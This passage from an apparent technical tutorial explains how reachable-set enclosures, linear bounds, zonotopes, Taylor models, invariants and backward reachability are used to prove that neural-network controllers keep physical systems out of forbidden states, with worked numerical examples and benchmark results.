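The computation starts with an enclosure E(0) that contains every initial state. At each step, the verifier finds a set E(k + 1) that contains every successor of every state in E(k). If E(k) contains the true set R(k), then E(k + 1) contains R(k + 1), because every state in R(k + 1) is the successor of a state in R(k). Each enclosure therefore contains the corresponding true set, and if no enclosure touches the forbidden set, no run can enter it.

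An enclosure that intersects the forbidden set is inconclusive, because it over-approximates the reachable set and the intersection may contain only states that no run reaches.

### The lost dependency

The main difficulty appears even in a very small system. Take

x′ = x + u, with u = −0.5x

where x starts between −1 and 1 and the forbidden set contains every state at least 2 away from zero. Substituting the second equation into the first gives x′ = 0.5x, so the true interval halves at each step.

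Interval arithmetic handles each operation separately and records only a lower and an upper limit for each quantity. If x is between −1 and 1, then u is between −0.5 and 0.5. Adding the two intervals puts x′ between −1.5 and 1.5. To reach 1.5, the system would need both x = 1 and u = 0.5, but the controller outputs −0.5 when x = 1. The intervals don't record this dependency, so the computed width grows by half, although the true width halves. The next step starts from the larger interval and repeats the error.

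| Step | True interval | Interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.5 | ±1.5 |
| 2 | ±0.25 | ±2.25 |
| 5 | ±0.031 | ±7.6 |
| 10 | ±0.001 | ±57.7 |

After two steps, the computed interval overlaps the forbidden set. If the controller is changed to u = 0.5x, interval arithmetic produces the same intervals, but the run from x = 1 now reaches 2.25. The computed intervals therefore can't distinguish the first system, which is safe, from the second, which is unsafe.

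The verifier can fix this by storing the state as an expression in the initial state s instead of as two limits. At the first step, x = s and u = −0.5s, so x′ = s − 0.5s = 0.5s. After ten steps the state is s/1024. The verifier then replaces s with its limits, −1 and 1, which gives the exact limits of ±1/1024, or about ±0.001.

### Linear bounds on a network

A real network isn't a linear function, but a verifier can enclose it between two. Suppose the input z of a ReLU lies between l and r, where l is negative and r is positive. The output y = max(0, z) then satisfies

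αz ≤ y ≤ r(z − l)/(r − l)

for any slope α from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, and the lower line passes through the kink at zero. The upper line is also the limit that a mixed-integer solver works with before it starts branching.

Smooth activation functions need different lines. The sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Its right half bends downwards, so any tangent there lies above the curve and any chord lies below it. On the left half, these positions are reversed.

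CROWN, a widely used bounding method, combines these lines into bounds for the whole network. It works backwards from the output, replacing each unit with one of its two lines, until the bound is a linear function of the network's input. For an upper bound, it uses the upper line if the unit's weight is positive and the lower line if it is negative.

To see how this works, write the controller u = −0.5x as a network with two ReLUs:

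u = 0.5 · max(0, −x) − 0.5 · max(0, x)

For x between −1 and 1, the first ReLU is at most 0.5(1 − x), and the second is at least αx. This gives

u ≤ 0.25 − (0.25 + 0.5α)x

and adding x to both sides gives

x′ ≤ 0.25 + (0.75 − 0.5α)x

The right-hand side is largest at x = 1, where it equals 1 − 0.5α. The lower bound is its mirror image. The quality of the enclosure depends heavily on α:

| Slope α of the lower lines | Enclosure after one step | After ten steps |
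|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±1 | ±1 |
| 0.5 | ±0.75 | ±0.056 |
| 1 | ±0.5 | ±0.001 |

All three choices prove that the system is safe, whereas interval arithmetic fails at the second step. A slope of 1 gives the exact interval here, but other networks and questions need different slopes. α,β-CROWN, the verifier in the tutorial by Li and colleagues, adjusts these slopes to tighten the bound, and the α in its name refers to them. Any slope in the allowed range gives a valid bound, though a poor choice makes the bound looser.

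The final expression is easy to bound numerically when the inputs form a box. To find its largest value, the verifier sets each variable with a positive coefficient to its upper limit and each variable with a negative coefficient to its lower limit.

In *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Everett, Habibi and How (2021) insert the linear bounds into the equations for the next state before looking for the extreme values, as in the calculation above. They point out that using CROWN to find the smallest and largest possible outputs first, then letting the environment apply either one in every state, is far too pessimistic, because the controller wouldn't give both outputs in every state. Their method covers linear environments with bounded disturbances and sensor errors.

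The same idea helps when a controller picks the option with the highest score, as VerticalCAS does. Two scores may both lie between 0 and 10 even though the first is always one point higher. Bounding the difference between them can show which is higher, even when bounding each score separately can't.

### Boxes, zonotopes and polynomial zonotopes

After each step, the verifier has to store the enclosure. The simplest form is a box, which gives a lower and an upper limit for each state variable but can't represent a relationship between variables.

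Suppose the state has two components and each step rotates it by 45 degrees around the origin. The initial set is a square that extends from −1 to 1 in both directions. After one step, the square stands on a corner, and the smallest upright box around it extends to about 1.41. The next step rotates that box, so an even larger one is needed to enclose it. After eight steps, the real set is back where it started, but the computed box extends to 16. Control theorists call this growth the wrapping effect.

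A zonotope avoids it for linear steps. It is a set of the form

c + β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + … + β_q g_q, with each β between −1 and 1

where c is the centre and the vectors g, called generators, are the directions in which the set extends. To rotate a zonotope, the verifier rotates its centre and its generators, and the result is exact.

VerticalCAS gives a practical example. Suppose the ownship is descending at 19.5 ft/s, the intruder starts between 129 and 133 ft below, and the controller issues CL1500. If the pilot can choose any acceleration from g/4 to g/3, the possible pairs of relative altitude and climb rate after one second are

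(−116.2, −10.1) + β₁(2, 0) + β₂(−0.67, 1.34)

The factor β₁ represents the starting altitude and β₂ the pilot's choice. A stronger acceleration increases both the climb rate and the gap. The second generator preserves this link, which a box would lose. Each further second adds one generator for the pilot's new choice. As long as CL1500 remains in force, four generators describe the exact set after three seconds and cover infinitely many choice sequences.

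A ReLU whose input can change sign also adds a generator. For inputs between −1 and 1, a verifier can bound the ReLU with two parallel lines and write the output as 0.5z + 0.25 + 0.25β, where β is a new factor that covers the error. A wide network therefore produces hundreds of generators, and verifiers often merge small ones into a box to save time. Merging them may lose little precision. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports that, for a classifier with 200 units per layer, keeping only 128 of these error generators reduced the share of inputs that could be certified by at most 1.3 percentage points.

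Zonotopes are convex, so they enclose curved sets poorly. If x₁ ranges from −1 to 1 and x₂ = x₁², the possible states form an arc, but any zonotope around the arc also contains the space inside the curve. A polynomial zonotope allows powers and products of the factors, so it can describe the arc exactly as (β, β²). The description stays exact under any step made up of additions and multiplications.

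This exactness does not extend to the sigmoid. Xie and Alanwar prove that no polynomial zonotope of any degree equals the graph of a sigmoid over an interval. The verifier therefore replaces the sigmoid with a polynomial and adds a bound on the error, which enlarges the set.

### Taylor models for the dynamics

Physical systems move continuously between one output and the next, so the verifier must also enclose the solution of a differential equation. Many tools use Taylor models for this. A Taylor model of a function f consists of a polynomial p and an interval I such that

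f(x) lies in p(x) + I for every x in the given range

For x between −0.5 and 0.5, for example, sin x is within 0.0003 of x − x³/6.

To build a Taylor model of a system's motion, a verifier can start with a rough guess and integrate repeatedly. Suppose x changes at the rate −x, the initial state s is between −1 and 1, and the step lasts 0.1 seconds. The first guess is that x stays at s. Integrating the rate that follows from this guess gives s(1 − t), and repeating the process gives

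p(s, t) = s(1 − t + t²/2)

where t is the time since the start of the step. The verifier then guesses an error interval, say ±0.0002, and integrates once more with this error included. The new result differs from p by at most

0.1³/6 + 0.1 · 0.0002 ≈ 0.000187

This is within the guessed interval, which proves that the guess was large enough. With a guess of ±0.0001, the result would be about 0.000177, outside the guessed interval, so the verifier would have to enlarge the guess and try again.

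The polynomial covers the whole step, not only its end, so the verifier can't miss a violation partway through. Joining the sets for successive steps gives a flowpipe, a tube that contains all the runs. When the controller holds its output between updates, the verifier treats that output as an extra state variable whose rate of change is zero.

### One expression for the network and the dynamics

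A verifier can combine an existing tool for networks with an existing tool for differential equations. But if the network tool gives the other only a range of outputs, the dependency of output on state is lost, as it was in the interval calculation.

*POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) carries Taylor models through both parts. Every quantity in the system, including the values inside the network, becomes a polynomial in the initial state plus an error interval. In the example with u = −0.5x, the network's output is −0.5s instead of the interval from −0.5 to 0.5.

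The method processes the network layer by layer:

1. It applies the layer's weights and constants to the incoming polynomials.
2. It finds the range of each unit's input and approximates the activation function with a polynomial over that range.
3. It bounds the error of this approximation.
4. It inserts the incoming polynomials into the new one and adds the error.

For ReLU, the approximation is a Bernstein polynomial, a weighted combination of ReLU's values at evenly spaced points. Because ReLU is convex, this polynomial never falls below it, and the largest gap is always at zero. Lowering the polynomial by half that gap makes the largest errors above and below ReLU equal. For inputs between −1 and 1, the straight line (z + 1)/2 is then within ±0.25 of ReLU, and the quadratic ((z + 1)/2)² is within ±0.125.

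The polynomial with the smallest error at one layer isn't always the best choice for the whole network. In one example by Wang and colleagues, two polynomials approximate the sigmoid with errors of up to 0.00019 and 0.00024. With an uncertain input inserted, the first produces an error of almost 0.048 and the second 0.025. POLAR-Express therefore tries both a Taylor and a Bernstein polynomial for smooth functions, and compares them after inserting the input.

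The wrapping effect can also enlarge the error intervals, because each layer multiplies them by another weight matrix. POLAR-Express postpones the interval calculation by storing the original error together with the product of all the later matrices. On one small benchmark, its new treatment of ReLU gave tighter sets than the method's predecessor and reduced the running time from 7.1 to 1.8 seconds.

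Polynomials require more computation as the number of variables grows. A polynomial of degree 4 in twelve variables can have 1,820 terms, and the verifier needs a polynomial for every unit in the network.

### Where Taylor polynomials fail

Adding terms to a Taylor polynomial doesn't always make it more accurate. The sigmoid is smooth for all real numbers, but its formula divides by zero at the complex numbers πi and −πi, so its Taylor series around zero converges only for inputs less than π away from zero. If the enclosure extends beyond that range, extra terms make the approximation worse there.

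Chebyshev polynomials don't have this limit. A Taylor polynomial uses the function's derivatives at a single point, whereas a Chebyshev approximation uses values from across the whole interval. Xie and Alanwar compared the largest errors for the sigmoid between −4 and 4:

| Degree | Taylor | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 0.0018 |
| 32 | 700 | 0.00000000006 |

The sigmoid itself only takes values between 0 and 1, so a Taylor error of 2.1 makes the enclosure useless.

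Controllers often use a steeper sigmoid, σ(x/τ) with a small τ, to switch smoothly between two modes. This reduces the Taylor series' radius of convergence at the switching point from π to πτ. For an enclosure centred at a distance m from that point, the radius is √(m² + π²τ²). This is smallest at m = 0, so Taylor polynomials do worst where the controller switches modes.

In a complete control loop, the benefit is much smaller than the table suggests. Xie and Alanwar changed only the type of polynomial and measured the widest initial set that each version could follow to the horizon. At degree 4, the Chebyshev version handled sets 2% to 22% wider on most of their non-polynomial test systems. On an oscillator, the sets were 34% wider with a sigmoid network and 67% wider with a tanh network. Their first experiments had shown larger gains on some systems, but these shrank once they gave the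 Taylor version better error bounds.

Even a small gain can decide whether a system is proved safe. For an oscillator with damping that weakens away from the centre, the Taylor enclosure diverged at step 17 of 100, while the Chebyshev version proved the system safe for all 100 steps. On published benchmarks with their original, smaller initial sets, both versions succeeded and their enclosures agreed to eight digits. The two versions are identical for polynomial dynamics, and the Chebyshev version did slightly worse on individual ReLU layers. The remaining obstacle in the closed-loop tests is the wrapping effect, because both versions store the approximation errors in a box after each step.

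### Splitting the initial set

If an enclosure is too loose, the verifier can divide the initial set and analyse each part separately. The system is safe if every part is safe.

Splitting helps because approximations improve on smaller ranges. When a ReLU's input lies between −1 and 1, the ReLU is exactly linear on each half if the range is split at zero. For a smooth curve such as x², halving the range cuts the gap between the curve and its chord to a quarter.

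Everett and colleagues found that splitting can make a fast method with loose bounds outperform a slower, tighter method that doesn't split. Their linear bounds were looser than those of the best earlier method, which used a more computationally demanding kind of optimisation, but with splitting they reduced the excess size of the enclosures tenfold in half the time.

The amount of computation depends on how many variables the verifier has to split. Halving the range of each of n variables produces 2ⁿ boxes, and halving each range again multiplies that number by 2ⁿ.

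| Variables | Boxes after one halving | Boxes after three halvings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 64 |
| 6 | 64 | 262,144 |
| 12 | 4,096 | about 69 billion |

Verifiers can often keep the number of parts down by splitting only the variables that cause most of the error. In one set of tests, Xie and Alanwar always split the variable with the widest range, and the Taylor version needed two, three or four parts where the Chebyshev version needed one, two or three. Selective splitting works less well when many variables contribute to the error.

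Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, encountered this problem with a simulated ten-joint arm whose joint speeds were all uncertain. Without splitting the initial set, the computed range of the hand's horizontal position was 0.84 wide, compared with 0.48 in 100,000 sampled runs. Splitting the set into 512 parts reduced the computed width only to 0.74. Halving the range of each joint speed once would require 1,024 parts.

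### Branch-and-bound over the whole run

Branch-and-bound verifiers keep a list of unsolved cases and compute a bound for each. They remove the cases that the bound proves safe, split only the rest, and repeat. Li and colleagues note that a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of these cases at once.

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) applies this to complete runs of nonlinear systems. It connects a copy of the network and a copy of the environment's equations for each step, so linear bounds can pass through the entire run. CROWN-style tools already have bounding lines for activation functions, but the environment may contain terms such as speed times the cosine of the heading, which depend on two variables.

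For these terms, the method begins with a grid of points. Each point p has a lower value L(p) and an upper value U(p), chosen so that flat pieces between the points enclose the true function. The method then replaces all the lower pieces with a single plane. For any slope a, the plane a·x + b lies below the function if

b = the smallest value of L(p) − a·p over all grid points p

A similar plane lies above the function. The program can adjust the slopes to tighten the enclosure, as it does for ReLU.

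The CLIPPER algorithm can split a case in two ways. It can fix a ReLU to one of its two linear pieces or divide the range of a state variable at any step of the run. To choose a split, it uses gradients to estimate which one would improve the bound most. The proof remains sound because every run belongs to at least one of the new cases.

Splitting a later state can help when most of the error arises in the middle of a run. Akinwande and colleagues tested this with a limit of 96 cases. On two benchmarks, allowing later splits made the final enclosures 1.4 and 1.7 times smaller in volume than splitting only the initial state, but the runs took 25% and 15% longer.

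By default, CLIPPER encloses the states in a new box after every step, which is fast but discards the connections between steps. If a box fails the safety check, the algorithm recomputes that step's bounds directly from the initial state and the disturbances, which preserves the connections but takes longer.

Akinwande and colleagues tested the method on 12 problems from the 2025 ARCH-COMP competition. It proved six of the eight requirements that hold and computed enclosures for the four problems whose requirements fail. On adaptive cruise control, it took 0.5 seconds, while two solvers based on mixed-integer programs took 12 and 111 seconds. It failed on a quadrotor with 12 state variables and on a spacecraft-docking problem with only four, so the number of variables alone doesn't determine the difficulty.

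These results are for discrete-time versions of the systems, which may explain why the single-pendulum requirement fails here although three tools verified it in continuous time. CLIPPER is also limited by its use of boxes. This probably explains why CORA, which uses zonotopes, was faster on a vehicle problem and a navigation problem in which changes of heading rotate the set.

### Enclosures fast enough to use during training

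A verifier that runs only once, after training, can acceptably take minutes or hours. Shen and Chou wanted to compute enclosures thousands of times during training, so they designed their tool, DiffReach, to run on graphics processors.

Ordinary Taylor models suit these processors badly because the number of terms varies. DiffReach uses a fixed form,

c + Az + I

where z contains the initial state and the time, A is a table of coefficients and I is the error interval. A second version adds some terms that multiply time by the other variables. With n state variables, the size of these tables grows only as n².

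The tool also requires CROWN's upper and lower bounds to have the same slope. The network's output then has the same form as the Taylor model, a linear expression plus an error interval, and passes directly into the equations of motion. This preserves the dependency, as POLAR-Express does, but with much simpler expressions.

On a randomly initialised network with three layers of 96 units, DiffReach was about 100 times as fast as a version of CROWN that bounds all the steps together, and its enclosures were slightly looser. For six quadrotors with 72 state variables in total, it computed 100 steps in 0.20 seconds, compared with 0.14 seconds for one quadrotor with 12. The enclosures for position were on average 1.37 times as wide as the ranges in 100,000 sampled runs. Sampled runs rarely reach the true extremes, so the real excess was probably smaller.

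Long horizons remain difficult. When Shen and Chou extended the horizon up to fivefold for a quadrotor with a neural controller, 42% of the enclosures grew without limit. Splitting the ranges of the three angles that describe the aircraft's orientation reduced this to 24%.

### Training with sets

Two networks can give the same output for every input and still differ greatly in how easy they are to verify. Take the controller u = −0.5x again and add two hidden units that both compute max(0, x). One feeds into the output with a weight of 5 and the other with a weight of −5, so they always cancel:

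u = −0.5x + 5 · max(0, x) − 5 · max(0, x)

This controller gives the same output as the original for every input. But CROWN uses the upper line for one unit and the lower line for the other, and the errors don't cancel. For x between −1 and 1, its tightest bound on the next state is ±2.5, although the true range is ±0.5. With weights of 1 and −1 instead, the outputs stay the same and the bound is exact.

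Ordinary training has no reason to prefer the smaller weights, because it measures performance only at individual points. Training with sets adds a measure of how large the enclosure becomes. Shen and Chou minimise

task error + λ · average of log(1 + V)

where V is the sum of the widths of all the state variables over all the steps, starting from a small box around each training example. The number λ determines how much weight the enclosure gets relative to the task. Every operation in DiffReach is differentiable, so the training program can calculate how a small change in each weight would affect V, and adjust the weights to reduce it.

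This can make verification easier in two ways. The controller may learn to bring neighbouring runs closer together, which shrinks the true reachable set. It may also learn weights that, as in the example, produce smaller approximation errors, which brings the enclosure closer to the true set.

Early in training, the enclosures can be so large that their gradients are useless. Shen and Chou therefore start with a one-step horizon and gradually lengthen it while shrinking the initial box to the size they want. They used this procedure for neural controllers and for neural networks that predict how a system will move.

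The tests used 1,000 random initial sets for a quadrotor and for a robot that pushes a T-shaped object. The networks trained with sets performed only slightly worse at their tasks than conventionally trained ones. Their enclosures were much smaller and much closer to the spread of 64 sampled runs from each initial set.

A controller with a small V can still be unsafe, because the formula doesn't include the forbidden set and even a narrow tube can run into an obstacle. The finished controller therefore needs a separate check against the forbidden set. If a neural network also models the environment, engineers must allow for its prediction errors too.

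## Safety with no time limit

The exact programs and enclosures described so far stop at a fixed horizon, and a proof up to that horizon leaves every later step open. Take a system whose controller outputs u = −0.2x:

x′ = x + u + w = 0.8x + w

Here w is a disturbance, x starts between −0.2 and 0.2, and the forbidden set is x > 0.6. If w can take any value between −0.2 and 0.2, the largest possible x is 0.36 after one step, 0.488 after two and 0.590 after three. Safety can therefore be proved for three steps, but x can reach 0.672 after four. In general, a proof of safety for a fixed number of steps does not guarantee safety at later steps.

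Some tasks have a natural end. A VerticalCAS encounter is over once the aircraft have passed each other, so a long enough horizon covers all of it. Other tasks, such as keeping a robot balanced, have no last step, so no finite horizon covers them completely.

### No algorithm settles every case

Akintunde and colleagues proved that reachability with no limit on the number of steps is undecidable for ReLU agents. No algorithm can determine, for every such agent and every piecewise-linear environment, whether the system ever reaches a given set of states. They proved this for deterministic environments, and the result also holds for nondeterministic ones because they include deterministic environments as a special case.

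The proof shows that such a system can simulate any Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. No algorithm can decide for every Turing machine whether it eventually halts. An algorithm that could always decide reachability with no time limit could also be used to decide halting, so no such algorithm can exist.

The main difficulty is fitting an unlimited tape into a few numbers. Akintunde and colleagues store the tape in decimal digits. Each cell holds 0, 1 or 2, and the system's state consists of four numbers:

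- the machine's internal state;
- the symbol it is currently reading;
- a number whose digits list the symbols to the left, nearest first;
- a number whose digits list the symbols to the right, nearest first.

Suppose the left number is 0.12, the current symbol is 2 and the right number is 0.201. If the machine writes a 1 and moves one cell to the right, the update is

new left number = (1 + 0.12)/10 = 0.112  
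new symbol = integer part of 10 × 0.201 = 2  
new right number = 2.01 − 2 = 0.01

The integer part of a number jumps at each whole number, while a ReLU network's output is continuous. But with only the digits 0, 1 and 2, values between 0.23 and 1 never occur, so the network's output can rise from 0 to 1 in that gap, and likewise from 1 to 2 between 1.23 and 2. The machine halts exactly when its internal state reaches a certain value, which turns the halting problem into a reachability problem.

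In one version of the proof, the environment does all this computation and the network's output is constant. In another, the network computes the whole next state and the environment copies it. Making only the network or only the environment trivial therefore doesn't make the problem decidable.

The theorem still allows proofs that particular systems are safe for ever. An engineer can also, in principle, find a counterexample for any unsafe piecewise-linear system by solving the exact program for one step, then two, then three, and so on. If the system is safe, this search never ends. No method can detect every unsafe system and also confirm safety in every safe case.

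The construction relies on numbers with unlimited digits. If a computer stores the state as four 64-bit numbers, there are at most 2²⁵⁶ states, or about 10⁷⁷. A program could in theory explore them all, although no real computer could do so in practice.

### Invariants

A proof for unlimited time usually relies on an invariant, a set I with three properties:

1. I contains every initial state.
2. No allowed step leads from a state in I to a state outside it.
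3. I contains no forbidden state.

Every run starts in I, no step leaves I, and I contains no forbidden states, so no run ever reaches one. This holds for any number of steps, but engineers have to analyze only a single step from each state in I.

Suppose the disturbance in the opening example is half as large, with w between −0.1 and 0.1. The interval [−0.5, 0.5] is then an invariant. For any x in it, 0.8x is between −0.4 and 0.4, so 0.8x + w is between −0.5 and 0.5. The interval contains all the initial states, from −0.2 to 0.2, so x never exceeds 0.6.

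Computing the reachable sets step by step would never finish this proof, because each new set is slightly larger than the last. The largest x after k steps is 0.5 − 0.3 · 0.8ᵏ, which grows towards 0.5 without reaching it.

The set of all states that aren't forbidden is often not an invariant. The earlier system with an unsafe detour follows the rules x₁′ = 0.5x₁ + 5x₂ and x₂′ = 0.5x₂, and its forbidden set is x₁ ≥ 4. Every run that starts with x₁ = 0 and x₂ between 0 and 0.7 is safe. But the state x₁ = 3, x₂ = 1, which isn't forbidden, has a forbidden successor with x₁ = 6.5. None of these runs visits that state, but an invariant must contain the successor of every state in it. Engineers therefore need a smaller set, which can be difficult to find.

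### Barrier certificates and Lyapunov functions

A barrier certificate describes an invariant with a function B:

B(x) ≤ 0 for every initial state x  
B(x) > 0 for every forbidden state x  
if B(x) ≤ 0, then B(x′) ≤ 0 for every allowed next state x′

The states where B is zero or less form the invariant. For the interval [−0.5, 0.5], one suitable function is B(x) = x² − 0.25.

Some stricter definitions require that B never increases. This function fails that requirement, because a disturbance of 0.1 at x = 0 raises B from −0.25 to −0.24. The increase is harmless because B is still well below zero. For systems that move continuously, the corresponding conditions limit the rate at which B changes.

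A Lyapunov function V decreases along every run towards an equilibrium, so for any number c, a run that starts in the set of states with V ≤ c never leaves it. Each such set is therefore an invariant. If c is at least as large as the largest V among the initial states and smaller than the smallest V in the forbidden set, then V − c is a barrier certificate, which proves safety.

For the system with the detour, its earlier Lyapunov function V = x₁² + 50x₂² with c = 14 proves safety when x₁ starts at 0 and x₂ starts between 0 and 0.5. The start at x₂ = 0.7 is also safe, but no value of c proves it, so the proof needs an invariant with a different shape.

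### Certificates proposed by a network

Certificates are often hard to compute in practice, as Akinwande and colleagues point out. Engineers can train a second neural network to propose one:

1. They train a network B to satisfy the three conditions at a sample of states.
2. A verifier searches all the states for a violation.
3. If it finds one, they add that state to the training data and train again. If it proves that there is none, B is a valid certificate.

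Take the system with the smaller disturbance and a network with two ReLUs:

B(x) = max(0, x) + max(0, −x) − r

B(x) equals |x| − r, and training has to find r. If training first gives r = 0.4, the verifier finds that x = 0.4 and w = 0.1 lead to 0.42, where B is 0.02, so the candidate fails. If the next attempt gives r = 0.55, the verifier accepts it, because from any state with |x| ≤ 0.55 the next state is at most 0.54 away from zero. The verifier would accept any r from 0.5 to 0.6.

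The proof depends only on the verifier's check, not on how the network produced the proposed certificate. Testing a learned certificate on random runs, by contrast, only limits the probability of failure. But the verifier has to check the controller together with two copies of B, one for the current state and one for the next, which is a larger task than checking the controller alone. If the loop never produces an accepted certificate, the system may be unsafe, or it may be safe but the proof may need a larger network or a more precise verifier.

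### Checking the network and the environment separately

Proving that no step leaves the candidate set is usually the hardest part, because each step involves both the controller and the environment. Neural-network verifiers often can't handle the environment's equations, especially if the environment is nondeterministic. SMT solvers, which determine whether logical and arithmetic constraints have a solution, can handle the environment but scale poorly to large networks.

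Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, give each tool the part it can handle. They connect the parts with a "bridge", a statement about the state and the controller's output:

- for every state in I, the state and the controller's output satisfy the bridge;
- for every state and output that satisfy the bridge, all possible next states are in I.

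Their example of a counter shows why the bridge has to include the state as well as the output. The counter should go from 0 to 3 and then return to 0. The environment resets it if the controller's output is zero or more, and otherwise adds one. The controller outputs −1 at 0, 1 and 2, and 1 at 3. A bridge that allows either output at any count would allow −1 at 3, which takes the counter to 4. The proof succeeds if the bridge pairs −1 with counts 0 to 2, and 1 with count 3.

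Zhou and Tripakis construct the bridge automatically. Their algorithm bounds the controller's output over the whole candidate set and checks whether the next state could be outside it. If so, the algorithm splits the set and repeats the check on each piece. For example, one candidate for the system x′ = x + u + w with the smaller disturbance is [−0.55, 0.55]. Over the whole interval, u is between −0.11 and 0.11, so these bounds allow x′ to be as high as 0.55 + 0.11 + 0.1 = 0.76. But in the piece from 0.5 to 0.55, u is between −0.11 and −0.1, so x′ is at most 0.55. If every piece is 0.05 wide, they all pass the check.

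The splitting would never end for the candidate [−0.5, 0.5]. This interval is also an invariant, but the true maximum of x′ lies exactly on its edge, and the bounds for the top piece always go slightly past it. Zhou and Tripakis acknowledge that their algorithm may run forever, although it always finished in their tests. The algorithm can also reject a candidate by finding a piece from which every output within the bounds leads outside the candidate.

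The algorithm took seconds for networks with up to two layers of 1,024 units, in both deterministic and nondeterministic environments. Checking the network and the environment in a single formula exceeded the one-hour limit for every network larger than two layers of 56. In both cases, someone has to supply the candidate set, and rejecting that set doesn't show that the system is unsafe, since another set might work.

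### "Always" and "eventually"

Hosseini and colleagues search for invariants automatically, for agents with memory as well as those without. Their specifications use linear temporal logic (LTL), which can state that something always holds or eventually happens, with no time limit. Verifying LTL in full is also undecidable, so they combine three methods, each of which may fail to reach a verdict:

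| Method | "The agent is always safe" | "The agent eventually reaches its goal" |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a fixed number of steps | Can disprove | Can prove |
| Looking for a loop | Neither | Can disprove |
| Finding an invariant | Can prove | Can disprove |

A run that loops back to an earlier state without reaching the goal disproves the claim that the agent eventually reaches its goal, because the environment can repeat the same choices forever. On the frozen lake, the agent can slip against the edge and stay on tile 1, which is a one-step loop. An invariant that contains no goal state also disproves the claim.

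The loop search, as printed, appears to contain an error. It reports a loop whenever the sets of possible states at two different steps overlap, but the overlap may come from different runs. For example, if x starts between 5 and 10 and falls by 1 at each step, the sets before and after the first step overlap between 5 and 9, but no run repeats a state and every run eventually falls to zero or below. A correct search would require the same run to visit a state twice.

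One of the method's two ways to search for an invariant is to start from the initial states and add successors until a step adds nothing new. This works on the frozen lake, where the reachable set stops growing after four steps, but not for x′ = 0.8x + w, where it grows forever.

The other way starts from the whole state space and applies the step rule to it repeatedly. Suppose x in that system always lies in [−1, 1] and the disturbance is at most 0.1. After one step, every run is within 0.9 of zero, wherever it started. After two steps the bound is 0.82, and after eight it is 0.584, so no run can be in the forbidden set from then on. The verifier then only has to check the first seven steps from the actual initial states.

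Hosseini and colleagues tested their invariant search on Cart Pole, a simulated cart that has to balance a pole by moving left and right. The cart had to stay within one unit of the centre for ever, and the pole within a set angle, for which they tried 4.5, 6, 9 and 18 degrees. They trained three recurrent networks, and each search covered at most nine steps:

- The network with two layers of 16 units passed at all four limits, in 5 to 12 seconds each.
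- The network with one layer of 16 units failed at all four, in under 3 seconds each.
- For the network with one layer of 32 units, the search found an invariant at 4.5 degrees in 41 seconds but exceeded the limit of 10,000 seconds at 6 and 18 degrees.

A pole that stays within 4.5 degrees also stays within 6 and 18, so the proof for the 32-unit network covers the cases that ran out of time.

These proofs cover only runs that start with the cart at the centre and the pole upright. As with Lunar Lander, they apply only to a piecewise-linear approximation of the equations. The printed formula also limits the pole's angle in only one direction, presumably by mistake.

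Another test required a pendulum to swing upright eventually. Bounds alone were not enough to decide any of the twelve cases, and the exact program ran out of time on three.

### Working backwards from the forbidden set

Backward reachability starts from the forbidden set F and adds every state from which some allowed step leads into the set so far:

B(0) = F  
B(k + 1) = B(k) together with all states that have a successor in B(k)

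B(k) contains every state from which the environment could cause a violation within k steps. If it contains an initial state, the system is unsafe. If B(k) stops growing and contains no initial state, the system is safe for ever, and the states outside B(k) form an invariant.

In the example with the smaller disturbance, this takes a single step. A state x can lead to a state above 0.6 only if 0.8x + 0.1 > 0.6, which means x > 0.625. All such states are already in the forbidden set, so the backward set doesn't grow. With the larger disturbance, the boundary moves from 0.6 to 0.5, 0.375, 0.219 and 0.023. The fourth step moves it into the set of initial states, which matches the violation after four steps.

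Working backwards also gives the missing proof for the system with the detour. Suppose states with x₁ ≤ −4 are also forbidden, which makes the requirement stricter. The table shows which states enter the forbidden set after exactly k steps.

| k | Condition on the starting state |
|---|---|
| 0 | \|x₁\| ≥ 4 |
| 1 | \|0.5x₁ + 5x₂\| ≥ 4 |
| 2 | \|0.25x₁ + 5x₂\| ≥ 4 |
| 3 | \|0.125x₁ + 3.75x₂\| ≥ 4 |

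The last row adds no new states, so the backward set has stopped growing. The expression in that row equals 0.75(0.25x₁ + 5x₂) − 0.0625x₁, so its absolute value is below 3.25 for any state that meets none of the first three conditions. The state x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0.7 gives 0, 3.5 and 3.5 for the first three values, so it is safe forever, although this could not be proved with the Lyapunov function.

#### Why networks are hard to run backwards

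Running a network forwards gives one output for each input, but many inputs can produce the same output. If a ReLU outputs zero, its input could have been zero or any negative number. The inputs that lead to a given set of outputs may therefore form many separate pieces, and a network with 100 ReLUs has up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive units to consider.

A backward calculation also has very loose bounds on the ReLUs, because it must at first allow any state in the system's operating range. In a forward calculation, the current enclosure limits the input of every ReLU, so many ReLUs stay on one linear piece.

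### FABRIC

FABRIC, the strategy that Akinwande and colleagues published in March 2026, repeatedly tightens the loose bounds. It encodes the controller and enclosures of the environment's equations as a mixed-integer program and requires the next state to lie in the target set. Minimising and maximising each state variable gives a box that contains all the states that could reach the target in one step. The method then uses this box as the new range of allowed states, which tightens all the bounds, and solves the program again. It stops after ten rounds, or earlier if a round barely shrinks the box.

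They compared this with an earlier tool, HyBReach-MILP, over five backward steps. For a simple car model with a medium-sized network, the box had 1/40 of the volume and took 125 seconds to compute instead of 4,981. For a model of a rotating aircraft with six state variables, it had about 1/3,000 of the volume and took 1,060 seconds instead of 1,903.

These boxes may be too large, which is harmless in a safety proof. A proof that the agent reaches a goal needs a backward set containing only states from which the agent gets there under every allowed disturbance, so this set may be too small but not too large. FABRIC samples states, proposes a box based on those that pass, and then confirms with a forward enclosure that the whole box leads to the goal.

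To verify safety, the complete strategy encloses the states forwards from the initial set for most of the horizon's steps and backwards from the forbidden set for the rest. The system is safe over the whole horizon if no forward enclosure touches the forbidden set and the last one doesn't touch any of the backward sets. The table gives the times in seconds for the medium-sized networks.

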